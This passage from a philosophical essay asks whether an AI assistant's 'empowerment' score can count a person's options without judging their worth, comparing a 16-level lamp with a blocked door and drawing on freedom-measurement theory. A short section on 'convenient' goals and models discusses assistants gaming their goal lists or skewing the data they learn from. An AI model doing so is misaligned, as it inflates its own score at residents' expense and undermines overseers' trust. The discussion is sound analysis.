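
2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′ | s)^ζ 2^I(s′)

Here Pr(s′ | s) is the probability that a person who wants to reach s′ next will succeed. The formula starts with 1 for the current state and adds the score of each possible next state, reduced for delay and unreliability. It is exact if each state has only one possible history. Where different routes lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham reinterpret each goal as a finite course of events. The formula then counts every route separately, so repeated use of the lamp dominates the score again. Without discounting, the 16-level lamp allows 1,118,481 courses of events of up to five steps, or 20.1 bits, while the same count for visible changes in DOOR is only 24, or 4.58 bits. Even a lamp that is only on or off allows 63, more than DOOR.

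States also limit which goals a designer can write down. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of wanting to eat an apple after finishing a coffee. A set of states can express this goal only if each state records enough of what happened before. Similarly, a designer cannot write down a goal about calling a relative if the assistant's model leaves out phone calls.

An assistant that meets new situations every day needs new models for them, so a human designer may not write the state description. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn ordinary descriptions of situations into formal games with players, states, actions and probabilities. The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a game that ran and passed a check for internal consistency,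 but only 28 had the same structure as the reference. Average agreement with the reference was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the main error was adding structure that the reference lacked.

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because several versions of a situation can be reasonable and agreement also falls when a model splits or merges states. But splitting or merging states changes the count of attainable states. In another test, with 14 culturally sensitive scenarios, naming the country changed the structure that most of the language models produced but barely changed the results of automated checks of meaning. Djaffal and colleagues compared the games over only three transitions and did not calculate anyone's power in them. Their results show that descriptions vary a great deal, but not how often the variation would change what an assistant does.

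### Convenient goals and convenient models

An assistant that could influence its own goal list could easily raise its score. For example, replacing "the lamp is on" with 15 separate goals raises LAMP from 1 bit to 4 without changing anything in the flat. The assistant could also add goals the person has already attained, or assume that people carry out every plan perfectly. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training, the level of detail or the choice of goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets. They are particularly concerned about wishful thinking in the model of human behaviour.

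Ruiz-Serra and colleagues go further and state that a robot maximising a capability objective can game the choice of its goals. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an "architectural repair", but give no details of the repair. An obvious precaution is to have someone other than the assistant set the list and the model, and to prevent the assistant from editing them. This removes the direct incentive to game them, but it assumes that person writes the list well, and a fixed list goes out of date.

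If the assistant instead keeps learning from the people it serves, it can influence its model without editing it. For example, if it keeps a door blocked, the data will contain no trips outside. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) analyses learning from data that a model's own predictions have changed. It finds that the more a model affects the data, the less anyone can learn from them, and it warns that self-fulfilling predictions can create "an empirical echo chamber". The paper doesn't study assistants, but its general result fits the blocked door well. Heitzig and Potham mention a possible answer called counterfactual querying, in which the model is asked what would happen if its prediction had no influence. For the flat, that would require good evidence about what the person does when the door is clear.

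Heitzig and Potham also limit the damage from a faulty measure by having the robot maximise it "softly", choosing better-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. In a single choice between LAMP and DOOR, with one goal per lamp level and the remaining parameters set to 1, the assistant chooses each action in proportion to its number of attainable goals, 16 to 3, so it still chooses LAMP 84% of the time. Softness seems more useful against small errors in the score than against a list that consistently favours the wrong things.

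### Weighting the goals

As another remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. The assistant could learn these weights over time. If it learned quickly, it would behave more like an ordinary assistant that infers what people want, and if it learned slowly, it would keep protecting a wide range of options.

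Weights can largely solve the problem of splitting, because the variants of a goal share its weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the person wants something from the lamp, a 50% chance for the door and a 40% chance for the call. The weighted sum for LAMP is 0.10 whether the list has two lamp goals or 16. The sum for DOOR falls from 0.95 with two equally likely lamp goals to 0.906 with 16, because the person is less likely to want the level at which the lamp is fixed. DOOR wins easily with either list. With 16 levels, LAMP would win only if the lamp had more than about 52% of the total weight.

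This is the most promising repair, but it drops the axiom that the score ignores what goals are about, so the original derivation no longer supports it. It also requires some knowledge of what people want, though less than an assistant needs to infer one person's current goal. And how likely people are to have a goal does not measure how much it matters, so the emergency exit would again count for less than the hall light, because people want to use it far less often.

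Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from the way large language models represent human goals, using statistical data about people in general rather than about one person. The assistant would then not have to study its user's private wishes. The approach assumes that the data cover the goals of people who write little or need unusual things, and that the language model does not divide some subjects into more goals because people write about them more. Weighting the goals would help with this uneven division only if the weights came from evidence about what people want rather than from how often a subject appears in text.

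### Requiring several descriptions to agree

A designer who cannot settle on one list could give the assistant several and require its decisions to be justified under every one. By the definitions above, an arrangement that lets the person attain every possible goal at least as reliably as another scores at least as high on every list. The assistant can therefore still move the furniture to where it blocks nothing, without anyone deciding how many goals to list for the lamp.

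LAMP and DOOR each allow something that the other doesn't, so their ranking can depend on the list of goals. If one list had 16 lamp goals and another had two, an assistant that needed the same ranking from every list would not choose between them. It would also leave the furniture in front of the door if clearing it meant locking the lamp at one level. The outcome would then depend on how the flat was arranged at the start and on which lists the designer considered reasonable enough to include.

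Rules that always produce a decision need a further assumption about how to compare scores from different lists. DOOR scores 1.58 bits on both lists, while LAMP scores 4 bits on the list with 16 lamp goals and 1 bit on the list with two. An assistant that maximises the lowest score across the lists therefore chooses DOOR. An assistant that minimises the largest possible loss chooses LAMP, because LAMP is at most 0.58 bits behind DOOR, while DOOR can be 2.42 bits behind LAMP. Averaging the scores also favours LAMP. The list with more lamp goals has more influence under the last two rules because it produces larger differences in score, even though both lists describe the same lamp.

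## Whether options can be counted without judging their worth

Economists and philosophers who tried to measure freedom faced the problem of the lamp decades before anyone proposed an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment. They wanted to compare opportunity sets, the options open to different people or under different policies, without first deciding which options are worth having.

### Three conditions that lead to counting

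In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) set three plausible conditions for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer. The first is that any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, however good or bad those options are. The second is that two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third, called independence, is that adding the same option to two sets that both lack it leaves their order unchanged. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions ranks sets by how many options they contain, a rule they call naive.

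The proof starts from the tie between the single options a and d. Adding b and c to both sides keeps the tie, so {a, b, c} ranks level with {d, b, c}. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes a set's rank. Repeated swaps can turn any set into any other of the same size, so all sets of the same size tie. The set {a, b} also ranks above {a}, and adding c to both sides keeps that order, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. In the same way, adding any new option to a set raises its rank.

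Empowerment gives the same ranking in a deterministic world. Pattanaik and Xu do not discuss empowerment, and the link is derived here from the two definitions. Let the options be the outcomes that the person can reach and that the model represents as distinct. If there are K of them, the score is log₂ K, which rises with K, so ranking by bits is the same as ranking by count. The score also meets each condition. A single outcome always scores 0 bits, two outcomes score 1 bit, and an outcome that is new to both arrangements adds one to both counts.

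The two rules rank arrangements in the same order when the number of outcomes is certain, but they can disagree when it is uncertain, because the size of the differences then matters too. Suppose one arrangement will give the person either 16 outcomes or just one, with equal probability, and another is certain to give five. The first has the higher average count, at 8.5 outcomes, but the second has the higher empowerment, at 2.32 bits compared with an average of 2. Empowerment is therefore the more cautious rule, though like counting it takes no account of what the outcomes are.

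Anyone who thinks the assistant is wrong to choose LAMP must reject one of the three conditions or dispute the list of options the conditions apply to.

### Two cars or a car and a train

Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, recounts the standard objection to the counting rule, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one, but the rule ranks them equally. The example challenges independence. A red car alone and a train alone each offer no freedom, yet adding a blue car to each seems to make the pair with the train offer more freedom, because the blue car is so much like the red one.

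Empowerment also doesn't account for what outcomes are worth. Each extra outcome adds less to the score than the one before, but the amount depends only on how many outcomes there already are. A person with 16 outcomes gains 0.087 bits from a seventeenth, whether it is another level of the lamp or standing in the street.

One remedy is to count groups of similar options. *Diversity*, by Nehring and Puppe, describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu in which the score is the smallest number of groups that can hold all the options, when all members of a group must be similar to each other. If two lamp levels are similar when they are at most two notches apart, the 16 levels need six groups, and LAMP still beats DOOR if DOOR's four outcomes are all dissimilar. At three or four notches, the levels need four groups and the arrangements tie. At five notches, they need three groups and DOOR wins.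 The ranking therefore depends on the similarity threshold, which the designer has to choose.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, use more information. They give each relevant attribute a weight and define the diversity of a set as

v(S) = Σ λ_f

where λ_f is the weight of attribute f and the sum runs over every attribute that at least one member of S has. Each attribute counts once, however many members share it. If "car" has a weight of 5, each colour of car 1 and "train" 6, any vehicle alone scores 6. The two cars together score 7, while the blue car and the train score 12.

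Applied to the flat, the formula assigns a weight to each lamp level, to the open door and to the call. Both arrangements include a shut door, no call and one particular lamp level. LAMP adds 15 further levels, and DOOR adds the open door and the call. DOOR ranks higher if its two additions together weigh more than the 15 levels, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

An attribute can also cover a range of brightness levels instead of a single one. If the only relevant attributes are "at least this bright" and "at most this bright", a lamp that can only be off or at full power is as diverse as one that also has a thousand levels in between. This solves the problem of splitting the lamp's range, but only if we assume that nobody wants a middle level for its own sake.

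Nehring and Puppe also show that comparing options in pairs is not always enough. Their example uses four yes-or-no features, which we can read as the states of a lamp, a door, a radio and a heater. Two arrangements allow four outcomes each, and in both, any two outcomes differ in exactly two devices. Empowerment is 2 bits in both arrangements, but the door can be open in only one of them. Nehring and Puppe's measure ranks that arrangement higher, provided that attributes of the same generality have equal positive weights. The drawback is that somebody may have to set a great many weights. For 16 options there are 65,535 possible attributes, although assumptions about how the attributes fit together can reduce this number greatly.

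Biologists measure how varied a population is with Shannon entropy, which is also the quantity in the counting rule for deterministic worlds. Nehring and Puppe object that it treats any two individuals as either completely identical or completely different, and that the result is rather arbitrary because it depends on how the classes are fixed. An assistant that scores the lamp by capacity treats outcomes in the same all-or-nothing way.

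Measuring the diversity of options still requires value judgements, because similarity depends on what someone cares about. Garnett takes an example from Lawrence Crocker, who held that a person free to be a pitcher or a poet is freer than one who can be a pitcher or a shortstop (two positions in baseball). If we classified jobs by first letter, the pitcher and the poet would be the similar pair. Nobody classifies jobs that way, but only because of interests that people happen to share.

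These shared interests may be less contentious than judgements of worth. Garnett observes that two people can agree that contraception and abortion differ more than two packets of contraceptives do, and still disagree fundamentally about which pair is more valuable. A designer could similarly ask people which outcomes are alike without asking which they want. I think this is an advantage, but only a partial one, because the designer still needs some basis for weighting the lamp, the door and the call.

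### Traffic lights and worship

Charles Taylor argued against measuring freedom by counting in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). Negative liberty is freedom from interference by other people, and Taylor rejected the view that it involves no judgement about people's purposes. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Most believers worship in public perhaps once a week, while a driver in London may stop at red lights many times a day. By a simple count of restricted acts, Albania could be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd, because worship matters to people in a way that crossing a junction without delay does not.

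Measuring empowerment over whole trajectories can reproduce the absurd result that traffic lights restrict people more than a ban on religious services. A ban that removes one independent yes-or-no choice a week reduces weekly empowerment by 1 bit. Ten red lights a day, each removing the choice between crossing and waiting, reduce it by 70 bits. If only the state on Sunday night counts, the lights make no difference, because the driver has reached every destination by then. The ban still reduces empowerment by 1 bit if that state records who attended a service, and otherwise makes no difference. Either of Taylor's countries can therefore rank higher, or they can tie, depending on what is measured.

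A complete count would probably put Britain ahead, as a defender of counting could point out, because Albania restricted far more than worship, including travel, speech and property. But the ban on worship would add little to Britain's lead, since a country that banned worship and nothing else would lose very little in the count.

Taylor went further, arguing that if some purposes matter more than others, people can be wrong about which of their own desires matter, and fear or spite can restrict their freedom as a locked door can. His critics can agree that worship is more important than a quick drive without accepting this further step or letting a government, or an assistant, decide which of a person's desires are authentic.

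### Freedom by physical extent

Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) is the most thorough reply to Taylor. Carter distinguishes the value of being free to do particular things, such as worship, from the non-specific value of freedom as such. People make mistakes about what is worth doing and learn from experiments nobody planned, so they have reason to want freedom whose use they cannot yet foresee. If freedom has this kind of value, it makes sense to ask how much freedom someone has.

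Carter argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* that whether a person is free to do something does not depend on whether it is good, so it is inconsistent to let the goodness of options determine how much freedom the person has overall. Garnett makes a similar point with bags of apples. If your apples are better than mine, you may be better off for apples, but you do not have more of them. Taylor can accept this and reply that the amount of freedom is then less interesting than it seemed.

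Carter measures the amount of freedom by the extent of the physical changes a person can make to the world. He hopes this will avoid overcounting near-identical options. Someone who can already buy one washing powder gains little freedom from a second brand, because they could already wash their clothes and the main new action is taking a different packet off the shelf. So 21 brands need not give three times as much freedom as seven.

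Matthew Kramer objected that Carter's formula counts combinations of actions that a person can perform together, so washing clothes is counted once with buying the first brand and again with buying the second. Carter conceded in 2004 that his formula was probably at fault. Garnett adds a problem that a better formula would not fix. One restaurant offers fifty varieties of wine and another offers fifty merlots, at the same price and strength. The physical effects of drinking the wines are practically the same, but the choice at the first restaurant is much more varied.

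Robert Sugden doubts that physics deserves its privileged place, since a biologist or an artist would describe the same changes differently. He argues that every measure of opportunity rests on assumptions about what people normally want, and so is biased against originality. Carter answers that his measure can be neutral between rival views of the good life even though he has a moral reason for adopting it. Garnett thinks this reply is basically sound, because the reasons for valuing opportunity also indicate which description of it to use. Garnett concludes that a good assessment combines the number of options, their variety and the value of particular ones, with weights that only philosophical argument can settle.

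### How much of this carries over to an assistant

The case for non-specific value carries over well to empowerment, because options with no known use insure against a wrong guess about what the person wants. But Garnett points out that varied options provide better insurance. If a blue car turns out to be the wrong way to travel, a red car is likely to be wrong for the same reasons, so a train is a better backup. Options valued as insurance should therefore not all count equally.

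With Carter's physical measure, the designer would at least no longer decide how to divide the lamp into levels. Turning a dial moves very little matter, far less than walking out of the front door. A phone call also moves very little, so it would count mainly through its consequences, such as an ambulance arriving, and the designer would again have to decide how far ahead to look.

Uniform physical units also leave someone to choose the size of the unit, and that choice can reverse a ranking. This example is not Carter's, and it only counts positions, which is cruder than his formula. One person can ride a stairlift to any point on a ten-metre rail, and another can move a piece anywhere on a board one metre square. In units of 50 centimetres, the rail has 20 positions and the board has four. In units of 10 centimetres, both have 100. In units of one centimetre, the rail has 1,000 and the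 board has 10,000. The ranking reverses without anyone adjusting the description to favour either person, because positions on a surface multiply faster than positions on a line as the units shrink.

Empowerment and negative liberty also differ in what they count as a restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, most defenders of negative liberty count only obstacles that other people create. On this view, someone locked in by a neighbour is unfree to leave, while someone trapped by a snowdrift is merely unable to. Empowerment treats the two cases alike, which suits an assistant that should clear snow, but the score doesn't reflect that the neighbour did anything wrong.

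Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree whenever somebody has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Empowerment captures this poorly because it takes the assistant's expected behaviour as given, so a person who depends entirely on a reliable assistant scores well. Defenders of negative liberty reply that such a person is more likely to face constraints later, which an assistant could represent as a chance that its help will stop. They also say that people who must defer to others to get what they want can perform fewer combinations of actions than people who get it unconditionally.

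That last idea fixes the kitchen example from the section on whose actions count, where the assistant scored higher by moving three of the seven items out of the person's reach to make room for an eighth. Suppose the state records both which item the person ends up with and who took it down. With three items in the low cupboard, the person has 11 possible outcomes: nothing, seven items fetched by the assistant, or three taken without help. The score is 3.46 bits. With all eight items on high shelves, there are nine outcomes and the score is 3.17 bits, so the assistant leaves the cupboard alone. The fix works because the designer believed that doing things for oneself matters and built that belief into the state. A designer could also record which hand the person used, and the score would count that difference too.

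### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

If counting options needs a description of what matters, someone could write one. Martha Nussbaum, in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), lists ten central capabilities that she thinks every society owes its citizens. They include bodily health, freedom to move from place to place, ties to other people, play, and some control over one's surroundings. Each has a threshold, and having more of one does not make up for falling short on another. She wants people of different religions and philosophies to be able to accept the list for their own reasons, and she leaves the details to each society.

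Amartya Sen, who founded the capability approach on which Nussbaum builds, declines to fix a list of capabilities. He agrees that some capabilities matter more than others, and Garnett quotes him as finding it absurd to separate the extent of freedom from people's preferences among their options. But he objects to theorists drawing up a final list without public discussion. In his view, the capabilities to include and the weight each deserves depend on the purpose and the circumstances. The people concerned should decide both through discussion, he argues.

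An assistant that followed Nussbaum's list would reject LAMP because the person cannot leave or reach anyone by phone, and no number of lamp levels would compensate for that. The list is less helpful once an arrangement passes every threshold, or when no available arrangement does. It also doesn't specify a representation, so somebody still has to decide which states of the flat count as having ties to other people. Sen's answer avoids imposing a theorist's choices, but an assistant needs some basis for acting while the discussion goes on.

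The two disagree partly because people who have lived with few options often stop wanting more. Both recognise this, but Nussbaum treats it as a reason for a list of entitlements that does not depend on what people currently ask for. In the flat, a resident whose relative has long discouraged going out might agree to leave the door out of the model, but an entitlement to move freely would keep it in.

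### Who should choose the description

Heitzig and Potham hold that a structural measure is less partisan than an attempt to work out what people want. By "structural" they mean based on the available states and actions and the probabilities that connect them, rather than on what events mean. They were inspired by Sen's capability approach but avoid a list of basic capabilities, which they note is difficult to compile. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant can be safe and useful while remaining completely agnostic about people's goals.

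The claim that options can be counted without judging their worth is partly right. A model of doors and phones requires less intrusion into someone's life than a model of their wishes, and people with opposed goals can often agree on it. Garnett illustrates this with a dictator who first permits only what he approves of, and later permits a wide variety of things as well. The dictator still decides what counts as variety, but his subjects are much freer than before. Even a model of doors depends on human judgment, though, since someone had to decide that a door is one object with two states. A wrong guess about one person's wishes harms that person and may come to light when they complain, but a poor description built into a product would mislead every copy of the assistant in the same direction, and the people affected might never learn why their doors stay blocked.

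One could also argue that hidden choices are worse than declared ones, even when the declared ones are more openly partisan. Heitzig and Potham come close to this view when they praise their measure for handling people's knowledge and limitations explicitly and transparently, and so do Takahashi and Hayashi when they ask researchers to state their coarse-graining. On this view, a list that includes "can leave home" is better than 16 lamp levels in a configuration file, because a resident can read the list and object to it.

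I agree, but people may learn very little from a bare declaration. "Brightness in five bands" looks like a technical detail, and few readers would guess that four bands would have produced a tie between the lamp and the front door. A useful declaration would have to show which decisions change under other reasonable descriptions. Openness also has a drawback, since a landlord or a relative can see exactly which entry to lobby for.

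Another position is that the people affected should choose which distinctions between options count. This extends Sen's view of public discussion, and Csaky's demand that someone authorise the distinctions an assistant draws also supports it. Sugden's worry about originality is a reason to let people revise their choice as well. A painter who works at night may care about the difference between a lamp's ninth and tenth brightness levels, and a designer who merged the two for everybody would never find out.

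If the resident chooses which differences matter, the assistant does need some knowledge of what the person wants, but only a little. Saying once that small changes in brightness don't matter is much easier than explaining every day what one is trying to do, and the assistant still doesn't know where the resident goes after opening the door.

Cases are harder when other people are affected, because visitors, carers and neighbours may want distinctions that the resident would rather leave out. A resident may also choose under pressure, or be unable to understand what the choice implies. I would therefore combine the two answers. A short public list would name capacities that no household can remove, such as leaving and calling for help, and the resident would be free to describe the rest. Neither Nussbaum nor Sen proposed this for machines. The combination would settle the choice between LAMP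 and DOOR, but two residents of the same flat could still disagree about whether the lamp's brightness deserves two states or 16.
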